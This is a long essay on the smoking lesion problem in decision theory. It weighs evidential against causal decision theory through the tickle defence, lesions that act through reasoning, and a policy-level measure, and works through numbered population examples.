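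This rescues the defence only if thinking teaches Susan everything relevant about her desires, and Huttegger assumes this in his model. He calls the proposal modest and accepts that EDT and CDT still conflict for people who don't expect to be fully effective agents. Khan finds a further limit in Death in Damascus, a problem where you must choose between two cities and Death has probably predicted your choice. The outcome in that case depends on exactly how the correlation fades.

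### Other links between the lesion and the act

Perfect knowledge of her desires wouldn't help Susan if the lesion could also make her smoke in some other way. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested that it might affect whether people who intend to smoke actually do. Two people could then have the same craving and make the same decision, but the one with the lesion would be more likely to smoke. Ahmed replies that in this case Susan is choosing between abstaining and *trying* to smoke. Trying isn't evidence of the lesion, so EDT recommends trying. This reply succeeds because the lesion takes effect only after she has chosen.

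Casper (2020) gives a harder case in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, a survey of decision problems that advanced AI systems might get wrong. An honest, all-knowing predictor tells the chooser that either she has the lesion and will smoke, or she doesn't have it and won't. If Susan were told this, smoking would prove that she had the lesion and abstaining would prove that she didn't, however well she knew her craving. With our figures, EDT would value smoking at 11 and abstaining at 90. Casper thinks she should smoke anyway. The lesion may still affect her choice only through desire, so the defence must assume both that no other causal route exists and that Susan has no other evidence connecting her act with the lesion.

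### What becomes of the dying objection?

When these conditions hold, the abstainer in Neal's exchange doesn't represent EDT. An abstainer with the craving has acted against EDT, and one without the craving has no reason to smoke under either theory. So the smoking lesion problem is not a counterexample to EDT. Abstaining would bring Susan no better news, so EDT doesn't require her to give up the pleasure of smoking.

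The defence also helps a follower of EDT with the comparison of averages. They can say that averages matter only among people with the same evidence, and that Susan's evidence includes her craving. Among people with the craving, smokers do better on average than abstainers, by 27 to 26. Susan can therefore answer "If you're so smart, why are you dying?" without mentioning the lesion: "Most people with my craving get cancer, and the ones who abstained got it just as often." This gives her a reason to reject the dying objection while still thinking that average winnings can be evidence of good choices.

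Neal, who thinks people generally agree about Susan because of the causal story, finds the defence "perhaps too clever". He suspects that evidentialists came up with the tickle afterwards to get the same answer without mentioning causes. This may be true, but it doesn't show that the defence is wrong. If the values are 27 and 26, EDT recommends smoking, whatever the motive for calculating them.

The suspicion does matter if evidentialists want to count the general agreement about Susan in EDT's favour. Suppose that among people with the craving, 90 percent of carriers smoke but only 80 percent of the others do, because carriers have stronger cravings, and that Susan can't tell how strong hers is. EDT then recommends abstaining, by 36.7 to 25.5. Few people who thought Susan should smoke would probably change their minds on hearing these figures, since smoking is still harmless and she still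 can't do anything about the lesion. This suggests that Neal is right about where the common judgement comes from. An evidentialist would have to say that the judgement is mistaken in this version, or that people are thinking of the simpler case, in which Susan knows her own desires.

Neal also reports Ahmed's remark that if you can sense whether you have the tickle, you aren't in a real smoking lesion case, meaning one that could help to show which theory is correct. In that situation EDT and CDT both recommend smoking, so the case can't count against EDT or in favour of it over CDT.

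Critics of EDT can respond by supposing that Susan doesn't know her own desires, which brings the conflict back. Ahmed may object that such a case is unrealistic. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* maintains that EDT is in trouble if it gives clearly bad advice in any case we can coherently imagine, realistic or not. Judgements about very strange cases do deserve caution, but almost everyone is confident about what Susan should do, even though a lesion that gives people a taste for tobacco is already strange.

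Critics can also suppose that Susan knows her desires perfectly and that the lesion affects which decision rule she follows. Eells and Ahmed deny that a lesion could work this way, but Neal thinks it could.

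## Can a lesion work through the way a person reasons?

The tickle defence depends on the craving Susan feels before she decides, which serves as a warning. A lesion that changed how she reasons might produce no warning. Nozick saw the need for a cause like this in his 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem.

Nozick's would-be graduate student may have inherited a disease together with a tendency towards academic life. In a note, Nozick admits that the example "is not fully satisfactory". Someone who prefers an academic career already has as much evidence of the tendency as choosing one would give them. Becoming an athlete just to get better news wouldn't make it likely that they lacked the tendency. Nozick thus outlined the tickle defence twelve years before Eells's first paper on it.

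Nozick thought a better example would need an inherited tendency to *decide* in a certain way, which a person could detect only from their parents' genes or their own decisions, not from their preferences. Deciding the other way would also have to be evidence against the tendency, even for someone who decided that way to get better news. He said he couldn't see how to work out the details coherently for the graduate student.

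Nozick also imagined two brothers and a "dominant action gene". A dominant act is one that is better whatever the facts are, as smoking is for Susan. If one brother performs the dominant act, he almost certainly has the gene, so the other brother will almost certainly perform it too. The inference about the second brother is a little weaker, because he might have the gene and not act on it. If each step is 95 percent reliable, the chance that he acts the same way is slightly above 90 percent. The gene affects which kind of act a person chooses, whatever their tastes. Neal thinks Nozick found such a case as plausible as the other medical examples.

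### Which rule, or how well

A lesion might change which decision rule a person follows. Suppose that all 1,000 people in our example want to smoke, and that all of them believe smoking indicates cancer without causing it. Followers of CDT smoke and followers of naive EDT abstain. If the lesion makes people more likely to follow CDT, the population might look like this:

| | Follow CDT and smoke | Follow EDT and abstain |
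|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 400 | 100 |
| Others | 100 | 400 |

As in the original example, 74 percent of smokers and 26 percent of abstainers then get cancer, even though everybody wants the same things. We can call this a rule lesion.

A skill lesion would change how well people apply their decision rule without changing the rule. Suppose everyone tries to follow EDT, but some forget to count their own act as evidence. If 80 percent of carriers forget and only 20 percent of other people do, carriers again do most of the smoking. A skill lesion could also improve people's reasoning. If everyone tried to follow CDT and carriers were better at it, most carriers would correctly conclude that they should smoke, while most other people would abstain by mistake. A survey of who smokes and who gets cancer would give the same figures in all these populations.

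Neal focuses on the rule lesion. He mentions the other kind when he explains that people with the same beliefs and desires can choose differently because of their decision rules or "how well they apply these rules".

Some models that mention a person's decision procedure still describe the desire version. In *Functional Decision Theory*, the lesion determines which of two procedures an agent runs, but only by determining whether she likes smoking. An agent who knew her own tastes would therefore know which one she runs.

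### People who have never heard of the correlation

Ahmed calls the rule lesion absurd. In a passage that Neal quotes, he points out that a realistic lesion would make people smoke more whether or not they knew about it. But the choice between EDT and CDT affects what people do only if they believe that smoking indicates cancer without causing it. People who have never heard of the correlation will smoke for pleasure under either rule, and people who think that smoking causes cancer will abstain under either rule if they care enough about their health. A lesion that worked only by changing people's rules would therefore not affect whether these people smoke. Since a realistic lesion would affect them, Ahmed concludes that it must work in some other way.

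This shows that a realistic lesion needs another route to smoking. It doesn't show that the lesion can't affect the rule as well. Suppose it gives people a craving and also makes them more likely to follow CDT. The craving explains why carriers smoke more even if they know nothing about the correlation. Now consider the 500 people who have the craving, of whom 400 are carriers, and suppose they have all heard of the correlation. If 60 percent of the carriers and 40 percent of the others follow CDT, the numbers are:

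| People with the craving | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 240 | 160 |
| Others | 40 | 60 |

Carriers make up 86 percent of these smokers and 73 percent of these abstainers. Susan knows she has the craving, but smoking would still be evidence of the lesion, so EDT recommends abstaining by 31.8 to 22.4. This case has the feature Ahmed asks for, and it still defeats the ordinary tickle defence.

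Ahmed's argument also has less force against a skill lesion. Under both EDT and CDT, people who know nothing of the correlation shouldn't smoke if they would enjoy a cigarette slightly less than what else the money could buy. But if the lesion made people bad at weighing costs against pleasures, more carriers than non-carriers would smoke anyway, even though both groups had the same desires and whichever theory they were trying to follow.

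### A false belief that makes itself true

Neal accepts Ahmed's reasoning for a population in which some people don't know about the correlation or misunderstand its cause. But he replies that we can just as well imagine a population in which everyone knows these facts and wants to smoke. Smokers and abstainers would then differ only in their decision rules.

It is puzzling how such a correlation could begin, because until people believe that smoking indicates cancer, followers of EDT and CDT behave alike, and a rule lesion produces no correlation for anyone to discover. Neal's story addresses this by starting at a time when everyone wrongly believed that smoking and cancer were correlated and that smoking wasn't the cause. They all wanted to smoke but wanted much more to avoid cancer. Some smoked and others abstained.

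With our figures, a small false rumour is enough to start this. Suppose nobody has heard of any correlation and all 1,000 people smoke. Then a false rumour spreads that cancer is 2 percentage points more common among smokers, though smoking doesn't cause it. Escaping cancer is worth 100 units, so smoking now seems to bring 2 units of bad news and only 1 unit of pleasure. Followers of EDT give it up and followers of CDT carry on. Since most carriers follow CDT, cancer then becomes 48 percentage points more common among smokers, well above the rumoured 2.

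In Neal's story, researchers later confirm the correlation. They also run a trial in which they randomly assign people to smoke or abstain, enforce the assignment, and find no difference in cancer rates. When they interview smokers and abstainers, they find no difference in what the two groups believe or want. Everybody now knows all of this. Neal concludes that the only possible explanation is a common cause that affects both cancer and people's decision rules, whether or not they are conscious of following one.

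This goes a little too far, because the interviews would miss a difference in desires that people can't report, and a skill lesion would fit the same findings. But Neal can stipulate that neither is the case, and he needs only a coherent story. He admits that his is "rather implausible", but says it is not much more so than the usual story about a lesion that makes people want cigarettes.

As Neal notes, brain injuries and strokes can profoundly change how people think. A lesion that changed people's reasoning and also led to cancer would be a strange disease, but we can make sense of it. It is harder to believe that a whole population could have the same beliefs and desires. The craving example avoids this problem because Susan only has to know her own beliefs and desires.

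### Do rational people all follow one rule?

Eells rejects the rule lesion for a different reason. He argues that two rational people with the same beliefs and desires will judge the same act to be correct, whether or not either has the lesion. The lesion can affect what a rational person believes and wants, but not which rule she chooses.

In a passage Khan quotes, Eells supports this by claiming that the agent believes she owes her rationality to things like her training and "genetic make-up". She also believes that their influence on how she decides is "overwhelming", so the influence of the common cause is too small to matter.

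The claim about causes seems to allow that a lesion could work through a person's reasoning. If her genes can help to make her rational, a harmful gene or a lesion could presumably help to make her irrational. The lesion's influence would also have to be tiny to leave EDT's recommendation unchanged, since a gap of 2 percentage points between carriers and other people can be enough to make EDT recommend abstaining. Even if good training were by far the most important influence on people's reasoning, a gap of that size could remain.

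Eells's other argument depends on what "rational" means. Neal replies that it works only if everyone involved has settled on the correct decision theory, not if they are merely sensible people trying to be rational. That is hard to assume, because whichever side is right about Newcomb's problem, many careful people have been wrong for decades. If perfect rationality would remove the conflict between EDT and CDT, Neal thinks we should call that version of the problem uninteresting and look for another.

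Eells could respond that decision theory is about ideally rational people, so mistakes in reasoning are irrelevant. But Susan's statistics describe actual people, and she needs a reason to think that they don't apply to her. If she knew which rule was correct and was certain that she would apply it correctly, she would know what she was going to do before she decided. Someone who needs advice seems better described as only trying to be rational, and in that case her act will be evidence of whether she succeeded.

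A story that assumed EDT was wrong would be an unfair test of it. The story should be compatible with EDT being correct and with Susan believing that she is rational, as *Realistic Newcomb Problems* suggests. Neal's story meets both conditions. If EDT is correct, the abstainers are rational and the smokers are mistaken, but both groups think they are rational. Neal supposes that the lesion leads carriers to adopt a rule and also to believe that it is the rational one. Susan can therefore be confident in her own rationality without learning anything about whether she has the lesion, because she would be equally confident either way.

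### What if Susan knows her own rule?

An evidentialist can try to repeat the tickle defence with Susan's decision rule in place of her craving. Suppose she knows that she follows EDT. In the population with the rule lesion, 100 of the 500 followers of EDT are carriers, so she is a carrier with probability 0.2. Suppose too that followers of EDT occasionally smoke by accident, and that these accidents have nothing to do with the lesion. Smoking would then leave her probability of being a carrier at 0.2, which gives

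V(smoke) = 0.74 × 100 + 1 = 75

V(abstain) = 0.74 × 100 = 74

So EDT recommends smoking. Susan already got evidence that she doesn't have the lesion when she learned which rule she follows. Participants in online forums have similarly argued that an agent that knows its own source code can learn nothing about the lesion from its choice, because the choice follows logically from that code.

This argument threatens the whole story. If every follower of EDT knows her own rule, they all smoke, as do the followers of CDT, so there are no abstainers to compare with the smokers. Followers of EDT would still be healthier than followers of CDT, but smoking would no longer be a sign of anything, and it would be the right choice under both theories.

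The correlation disappears only if all of them know, however. Suppose nine in ten followers of EDT know their rule and smoke, while the rest don't know it and abstain:

| | Smoke | Abstain | Cancer among smokers | Cancer among abstainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No followers of EDT know their rule | 500 | 500 | 74% | 26% |
| Nine in ten know it | 950 | 50 | 51% | 26% |
| All know it | 1,000 | 0 | 50% | no abstainers |

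In the middle row, EDT still gives a person who doesn't know her own rule a strong reason to abstain, since abstaining has a value of 74 and smoking about 50. The theories still conflict for her, even though most followers of EDT no longer face this conflict.

Some people plausibly don't know which decision rule they follow. People feel their cravings every day, but EDT and CDT agree about nearly every ordinary decision, so a person's past choices give little evidence of which one she follows. Most people have never heard of either theory, though they may still follow one reliably, just as people can act on desires they couldn't describe. A philosopher who has defended EDT in print is more likely to know her rule, but even she might find herself taking both boxes in a real Newcomb problem.

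Knowing the rule is also not enough when the lesion affects how well people apply it. Suppose that among the same 500 followers of EDT, 10 percent of carriers and 2 percent of non-carriers smoke by mistake because of the lesion's effect on accidents. That gives 18 smokers, of whom 10 are carriers, and 482 abstainers, of whom 90 are carriers. Smoking would raise Susan's probability of being a carrier to 56 percent, and abstaining would leave it at about 19 percent. EDT recommends abstaining by 75.1 to 46.6. Susan knows that she follows EDT, but she can't know in advance that she will follow it correctly, so finding herself smoking would be evidence that she had made a mistake.

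### A mechanism that only the decision reveals

Ahmed himself describes a cause that self-knowledge can't screen off, in his discussion of the prisoners' dilemma. Neal's version of the dilemma has two embezzlers, Alice and Sue. Each gets $1,000,000 if the other cooperates, and each can take an extra $1,000 for herself by refusing to cooperate. Neither can affect what the other does. If Alice thinks that Sue reasons as she does, her own cooperation is evidence that Sue will cooperate. Suppose cooperating would raise her probability that Sue cooperates from p to p + δ, and refusing would lower it to p − δ. The difference in EDT value between cooperating and refusing is then

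2δ × $1,000,000 − $1,000

which is positive if δ is more than 0.0005. So EDT recommends cooperating on very slight evidence of similarity, while CDT recommends taking the $1,000.

Ahmed asks whether the tickle defence would remove this conflict. He agrees that it would if Alice and her partner share an inclination to take the money and she already knows she has it. But they might share "a chancy mechanism of deliberation". Alice could then know all her beliefs and desires, and notice which way she is leaning at each stage, without knowing what she will decide. Ahmed writes that "she can only find out about that by deciding what to do". Until then, either decision would be evidence about her partner.

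We can give Susan a mechanism of this kind. Suppose that everyone has the same beliefs and desires and thinks the decision over, and that halfway through they notice which way they are leaning:

| | Lean towards smoking, then smoke | Lean towards abstaining, then smoke | Lean towards abstaining, then abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Others | 50 | 50 | 400 |

Susan notices that she is leaning towards abstaining. Of the 650 people who lean that way, 200 are carriers, so her probability of being a carrier is 31 percent. It rises to 67 percent if she changes her mind and smokes, and falls to 20 percent if she abstains. Her decision is therefore still evidence about whether she is a carrier, even after she has taken her inclination into account. EDT recommends abstaining, which has an expected utility of 74, compared with 37.7 for smoking.

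The mechanism violates the main assumption of Eells's general argument, because 80 percent of carriers smoke and only 20 percent of other people do, even though both groups have the same beliefs and desires. Eells and Sober's later defence of EDT relies on assumptions about rational deliberation, so a lesion that disturbs deliberation would presumably be a problem for it too. Casper reaches a related conclusion about artificial agents, writing that the tickle defence can fail if an agent lacks a good model of itself or counts itself among agents that make decisions by a similar procedure.

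Neal finds it odd that Ahmed accepts this mechanism for Alice but dismisses the rule lesion for Susan, though the two positions are not strictly inconsistent. Alice's mechanism only has to explain why two people facing the same dilemma tend to decide alike. Susan's lesion, as Ahmed pictures it, has to explain why carriers smoke more even if they don't know about the correlation, and a difference in decision rules can't explain that. But Ahmed's objection is specifically to rules. If people can share a mechanism of deliberation that leads to one decision more often than another, he has no obvious reason to deny that a lesion could alter it. A lesion could do this even in people who had never heard of the correlation.

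Ahmed could still call such a lesion unrealistic, but his remarks about Alice suggest that he can imagine it perfectly well.

### What the story has to assume

The reasoning version therefore doesn't require Susan to be confused about what she wants. She may know her desires exactly and have read a good deal of decision theory, but before she decides, she can't know which argument she will finally act on or whether she will apply it correctly. This ignorance is fairly ordinary. Many people find both arguments about Newcomb's problem attractive and would have trouble predicting which one they would follow if they had to choose.

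A rule lesion that affects only whether people follow EDT or CDT can make smoking a bad sign only if it pushes them towards CDT. A commenter in an online forum imagined the opposite, a lesion that leads to early death and makes people more likely to follow EDT. In our example, this could mean that 400 carriers and 100 others follow EDT. If they abstained, most abstainers would be carriers, so smoking would be evidence of not having the lesion. EDT would value smoking at 75 and abstaining at 26, so its followers would smoke, as the followers of CDT already do. Nobody would abstain, and smoking would not be correlated with the lesion.

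Another commenter distinguishes the two versions much as Neal does. If the lesion doesn't affect your ability to reason, deciding to smoke after thinking it through isn't correlated with cancer, so you should smoke. If it does, the commenter considers the question badly defined, because you may be unable to carry out some strategies, or may manage to only some of the time.

The worry is reasonable if the lesion makes one of the acts impossible, since there would be no point in advising carriers to abstain if none of them could. But a lesion that only makes an act less likely is no more of an obstacle to advice than a person's education, which also affects the arguments she finds convincing. In the population with the rule lesion, 100 of the 500 carriers follow EDT and abstain, so both acts are possible for carriers.

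## Does the reply still succeed when the lesion works through reasoning?

Neal thinks the sick smoker's reply is "just as reasonable" in the reasoning version as when the lesion produced a craving. Suppose Susan smokes because she follows CDT, and later gets cancer. Carriers tend to follow CDT, so the lesion probably helped make her a smoker as well as making her ill. But smoking did her no harm, and abstaining wouldn't have removed the lesion.

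Neal calls this an intuitive judgement and supports it with a more ordinary case. Suppose you notice that some people make good decisions and others make bad ones, given what they believe and want, and that the good decision-makers get cancer more often. This would be surprising but not mysterious, since a gene might affect both thinking and cancer risk, or an early cancer might change the brain in a way that improves judgement. Neal asks whether you would then think you could avoid cancer by acting in ways you consider irrational, and wonders whether that idea is even coherent.

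If two neighbouring shops sold the same coat, one for $100 and the other for $150, the healthy people in this world would more often buy the expensive one, because they are worse at making decisions. But hardly anyone would think that paying the extra $50 protects against cancer.

But this case is less like Susan's than it looks. The people who overpaid were careless or confused, and none of them did it to get good news about their health. If you overpaid for that reason, their health might be little evidence about yours, so EDT needn't recommend the expensive coat. With a rule lesion, the abstainers in the survey abstained to avoid bad news, as Susan would. To make the cases match, we would have to add that people who overpay to get the good news also tend to be healthy. Most of us would presumably still keep our $50, but this story is much stranger than Neal's.

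### Why illness doesn't show that the smoker reasoned badly

In the desire version, a smoker and an abstainer may reason equally well but want different things. In the population with the rule lesion, they want the same things and differ only in how they reason, so "If you're so smart" now refers to the one relevant difference between them. Of the people who follow CDT, as the smoker does, 74 percent get cancer, compared with 26 percent of those who follow EDT.

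*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020), a short comic play, gives an example of experts with a record like this. Professor Causey, who follows CDT, works in a building where the electrical outlets scan people's brains. If an outlet predicts that you will touch it, it shocks you when you do and shocks you slightly harder if you don't. If it predicts that you won't touch it, it never shocks you, and it plays a pleasant tune if you touch it after all. Touching is better whichever prediction the outlet has made, so Causey touches every outlet and gets a shock every time. Children, cats and first-year students mostly leave the outlets alone and come to no harm. A visitor observes that the only people getting shocks are "shock-avoidance experts".

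The joke works because we normally judge expertise by results. If the graduates of one driving school crashed three times as often as other drivers, we would doubt the teaching, since crashes depend on how people drive. But Susan's cancer doesn't depend on how she reasons. Her rule affected only whether she smoked, and smoking is harmless. (Causey's case is harder, because the outlets respond to a prediction of the choice, as the predictor does in Newcomb's problem.)

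The reversed lesion, which pushes people towards EDT instead of CDT, lets us check this. Everybody in that population smokes, but most carriers follow EDT, so followers of EDT average 27 and followers of CDT average 75. The theories and the arguments for them haven't changed, but now the followers of EDT are the sick ones. If poor health showed that CDT was wrong in the first population, it would show that EDT was wrong in this one.

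A person's cancer is still evidence of which rule they follow, but it doesn't show whether that rule is correct. In the original population with the rule lesion, 370 of the 500 people with cancer follow CDT.

The lesion defence doesn't give the abstainer a new argument against CDT. If a lesion led Susan to follow CDT, she might doubt whether to trust it, but the abstainer's rule has a similar explanation, since people without the lesion tend to follow EDT. Each might have followed the other theory if their body had been different, just as they might have if they had gone to a different university. Learning this could reasonably make both less confident, but it doesn't favour either theory.

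The argument is stronger against a skill lesion. If Susan knew that carriers often made mistakes in arithmetic, learning that she was probably a carrier would give her a good reason to check her sums. She would have this reason because she already knew what carriers get wrong, and their cancer rate would not strengthen it.

### Is anyone at fault for how they reason?

When the lesion gave Susan a craving, she could deny responsibility for both while still accepting that she had chosen to smoke. If the lesion affected her reasoning, "through no fault of my own" seems to cover the choice too. People don't usually accept so broad an excuse. Nobody chooses their genes, and few people choose much of their early education, but we still blame a driver who didn't stop to think.

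The abstainer asked Susan why she is dying, so she has to explain only her cancer, and she can blame that on the lesion. She doesn't have to decide how far people are responsible for their reasoning. She thinks smoking was the right decision, so it would be odd for her to excuse it. If the abstainer also asks why she smoked, Susan can say that smoking was better by 1 unit whether or not she was a carrier.

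The same reply would be a poor defence if her reasoning had caused the harm, as it was when the cigarettes caused the cancer. For example, a lesion might only make people bad at judging risks. If a carrier ignores the label on a bottle of cleaning fluid, drinks from it and becomes seriously ill, she has an excuse, but her choice still made her ill.

The two cases differ when we hold the lesion fixed and change only the choice. The carrier with the bottle would have been fine had they chosen differently, but if Susan is a carrier, her chance of cancer is 90 percent whether she smokes or not. The lesion defence succeeds for her because her choice doesn't cause the harm, whether that choice resulted from a craving, a decision rule or a slip in applying one.

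Wells says that we don't blame people for being dealt a bad hand. A rule lesion is Susan's bad hand, and it also shapes how she reasons, but we can still ask how well she chose given that she has it. For a carrier, smoking is worth 11 and abstaining is worth 10, so by the causal standard she chose well. An evidentialist will reject that standard, but can't say that a different choice would have spared her the lesion.

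So Neal is right that the reply still explains the smoker's cancer, but it doesn't show that she reasoned well. She still needs an argument for CDT to show that, just as she did before the objection about her health was raised.

### Could the abstainer have done better?

The retort "You could have done better" was usually false in the desire version, because most healthy abstainers wouldn't have enjoyed a cigarette. In the reasoning version everyone wants to smoke, so all 500 abstainers would have been 1 unit better off if they had smoked. But it is now less clear that they could have chosen to.

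Neal notes that the smoker sees abstainers without the lesion as lacking the carriers' "clear-headed ability" to reason about choices. These abstainers could have done better only through an unusual effort, and such efforts are rare in the story. In our figures, only 100 of the 500 non-carriers smoke.

The abstainers had the option of smoking, since nobody stopped them. But the retort is also a criticism, and it is harsh to criticise people for missing something they were unlikely to see. A chess beginner who overlooks a forced win in six moves could have played those moves, in the sense that they were legal, but we would more readily say "You could have done better" to a grandmaster.

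The comparison with the beginner is fair if the lesion improves people's skill. Everyone in that population tries to follow CDT, but non-carriers tend to get it wrong. An abstainer has made a mistake by her own standards, and somebody could explain it to her. "You could have done better" is then true, and hearing it might help her next time.

With a rule lesion, by contrast, the abstainers may understand the argument for CDT and reject it, and they have applied EDT correctly. Only someone who already accepts CDT would describe them as lacking an ability, and in Neal's story both groups believe they are rational. Neal also quotes the philosopher John Pollock, who imagined a gene that makes neither side in Newcomb's problem irrational but only inclines people towards different choices "when they have not completely solved the problem".

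In Elga's play, Causey treats disagreement as a lack of training, saying that first-year students are "by and large irrational" because they haven't yet taken Causey's advanced course. A second professor, Evidentia, follows EDT and wants to give the visitor a painful shock because this would be good evidence that the visitor had avoided twenty shocks the week before. The visitor calls them both irrational, and each replies, correctly, that a substantial fraction of decision theorists would defend what they did. A smoker and an abstainer could have the same conversation. If the smoker says "You could have done better", the abstainer can agree that smoking would have been pleasant and wouldn't have caused cancer, and still deny that she made a mistake.

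The retort is weakest when the lesion makes people worse at applying their decision theory. Suppose everyone tries to follow EDT, but carriers tend to forget to count their own act as evidence, so they smoke. A sick carrier can still correctly blame the lesion for her cancer. But she has made a mistake by her own standards, even though smoking gained her 1 unit. If she tells an abstainer "You could have done better", she is appealing to a theory she doesn't hold.

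### What if everyone had to follow the same theory?

The survey compares followers of CDT, who are mostly carriers, with followers of EDT, who mostly aren't. Sjölander suggests a fairer comparison. He imagines a policy-maker who can make everyone follow the same theory, perhaps through education or regulation, and asks which theory would give the highest average utility. He writes this average as

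E(U(d))

where d is the theory that everyone follows. He thinks decision theorists need a measure like this because the usual figures, such as 27 and 74 or 51 and 50, compare acts, whereas the dispute is about the theories that recommend them.

Sjölander models the smoking lesion problem with one equation for each variable, and every variable depends on its causes and on chance. The variables include G for the lesion, A for smoking, Y for cancer and U for utility. He adds D for the decision theory a person follows and M for what the person believes about the population. Together, D and M determine what a follower of EDT or CDT does.

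In his basic model, the lesion affects smoking directly and has no effect on D or M. As he points out, this requires some people who follow neither theory, because otherwise there would be nobody whose smoking the lesion could affect. To get a rule lesion, we can make D depend on G. The lesion then has two separate effects:

G → D → A → U

G → Y → U

The first line runs from the lesion through the person's theory to smoking and its pleasure, and the second from the lesion through cancer to the loss of health. Smoking is harmless in our example, so no arrow leads from A to Y.

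| Theory | Average among its present followers | Average if everyone followed it |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 27 | 51 |
| EDT | 74 | 50 |

All 1,000 people smoke if the policy-maker enforces CDT, and all abstain if she enforces EDT. Either way, half of them are carriers and 500 get cancer. CDT's average rises by 24 units because its followers now include all the non-carriers, and EDT's falls by 24 because its followers now include all the carriers.

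Sjölander proves that CDT always does at least as well as EDT by this measure if two assumptions hold. The first is that people have correct beliefs about the figures their theory uses. Followers of EDT must know that smokers average 27 and abstainers 74, and followers of CDT must know that the averages would be 51 if everyone smoked and 50 if nobody did. The second is that a person's theory affects their utility only through what they do. In symbols,

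U(a, d) = U(a)

so someone who performs act a ends up equally well off whichever theory led to it. This assumption would fail if, to use his example, following CDT made people so introspective that they became unhappy.

All followers of a theory perform the same act, because they all apply it to the same correct population averages. By the second assumption, making everyone follow the theory then has the same result as making everyone perform that act. Followers of CDT perform the act that would give the highest average if everyone performed it. So no theory whose followers all perform the same act, including EDT, can produce a higher average than CDT.

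The result covers the reasoning version because Sjölander allows the lesion to affect people's theories and beliefs. Enforcing a theory overrides the lesion's influence on how people decide, but it doesn't remove the lesion or change its effect on their health. If a policy-maker had made Susan follow EDT, her risk of cancer would have been the same.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, had already reached this conclusion without the equations. Greene treats decision theory as an experimental science in which we can vary either people's acts or their theories and see what changes. In the smoking lesion problem, changing Susan's theory would change only how much pleasure she gets from smoking. Greene adds that this holds only if her theory never helped to cause the lesion.

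Suppose that following CDT gave 80 percent of its followers the lesion, while only 20 percent of EDT's followers got it. A survey would again find averages of 27 for CDT and 74 for EDT. But those would now also be the averages if everyone had to follow the theory, with 800 carriers under CDT and 200 under EDT. The abstainer could then answer the lesion defence by saying, "You have the lesion because of how you reason." Smoking would still be harmless, but adopting CDT would have been disastrous. Greene would count this as a form of Newcomb's problem, not a medical case. We can't tell from the survey figures alone which case we are in, so the smoker's reply relies on the stipulation that the lesion affects which theory people follow and not the other way round.

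The theorem also rules out mistakes, because a follower of CDT in Sjölander's model always does what CDT recommends. With a skill lesion, enforcing a theory wouldn't guarantee that people applied it correctly. The average in our example is always 50 plus the proportion of people who smoke. If half of those trying to follow CDT abstained by mistake, enforcing it would give 50.5. If 60 percent of those trying to follow EDT smoked by mistake, enforcing that would give 50.6. CDT would then do slightly worse than EDT, but only because fewer people smoked under CDT, since neither policy would prevent any cases of cancer.

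EDT's score of 50 also depends on people using statistics from before the policy. They abstain because smokers used to be sicker. Once everyone abstains, half the abstainers get cancer and there are no smokers to compare them with. Sjölander admits a "touch of circularity" in letting EDT choose acts by statistics that depend on those acts. He answers that people's beliefs come first and cause their acts, and that the facts may then turn out to match the beliefs. But if people learned that everyone now follows EDT by order, following it would no longer be a sign of good health. If occasional accidental smoking also had nothing to do with the lesion, EDT would recommend smoking, and enforcing EDT would give 51, the same as CDT. A tie is consistent with the theorem, but it means the 1-unit difference comes from applying EDT with outdated figures.

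### Does the measure assume that causal decision theory is right?

An evidentialist can object that Sjölander's measure was bound to favour CDT here. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes EDT as conditioning on an act, as a survey does, and CDT as intervening on it (setting it from outside), as a randomised trial does. Sjölander's measure also intervenes, but on the theory rather than the act. When a theory matters only through the act it leads to, the two interventions have the same result. His theorem then shows little more than that the theory that chooses by intervention does best when judged by intervention.

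Evidentialists could propose their own measure. Greene describes an experiment that records the average return of each act but doesn't control for anything correlated with it. This would measure a correlation rather than an effect, but Greene thinks that is unlikely to trouble an evidentialist. In our example, it gives 74 for abstaining and 27 for smoking. Wells makes the opposite complaint, that judging choices by their average return begs the question against CDT, because EDT maximises exactly that return. Both complaints seem fair. Neither measure can show which theory is right to someone who doesn't already accept how it compares people.

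Intervening on people's theories doesn't favour CDT in every problem, though. EDT can do better when a person's theory affects the outcome other than through the act, as Sjölander finds for some versions of Newcomb's problem. MacDermott and colleagues define functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares's rival to both EDT and CDT, as choosing by intervening on the decision rule. With a rule lesion, this gives 51 for a rule that recommends smoking and 50 for one that recommends abstaining. Neal also thinks functional decision theory should recommend smoking here.

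Evidentialists, too, should accept part of Sjölander's result. Suppose a health minister who follows EDT must decide which theory the schools will teach. She isn't one of the 1,000 people, and her decision is no evidence about which of them are carriers. EDT and CDT therefore both assign 51 to having everyone follow CDT and 50 to having everyone follow EDT, so by her own theory she should have the schools teach CDT.

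Susan could agree with the minister even if she follows EDT herself. If she knows nothing about her own rule and someone else will choose for her by coin toss, EDT values smoking at 51 and abstaining at 50, because she can't learn anything about her lesion from the result. An evidentialist can therefore accept that neither smoking nor the reasoning behind it damages Susan's health, which is enough for the lesion defence to explain why she is dying.

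The remaining disagreement is whether Susan, when she chooses for herself, should also care what her choice reveals. An evidentialist can say that she should, and therefore that she should abstain. Neal asks how such an evidentialist would explain away the intuition that she should smoke in the desire version. The tickle defence offers an answer. In the desire version, but not in the reasoning version, Susan's craving gives her evidence of the lesion before she decides.

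Ahmed's argument that requires less self-knowledge doesn't remove the difference. As *Realistic Newcomb Problems* presents it, the argument relies on the claim that an inclination to follow EDT is no evidence about the lesion. With a rule lesion, that inclination is strong evidence, and would lower the probability that Susan is a carrier from 50 to 20 percent.

An evidentialist can therefore consistently recommend smoking in the desire version and abstaining in the reasoning version. The drawback is that Susan must give up a harmless pleasure in the reasoning version that she may enjoy in the desire version, only because the lesion gave her no earlier sign. Elga thinks defenders of either theory should explain why the opposite view of Newcomb's problem is tempting, and the same seems reasonable here. A causalist can say that the dying objection is tempting because people who reason well about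 their health are usually healthier for it. An evidentialist could say that we picture the lesion from outside, as the minister does, and forget that Susan's own choice is evidence for her. But Susan can keep that evidence in mind and still see that abstaining would not change her health.

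## Should you pay to learn whether you have the lesion before deciding?

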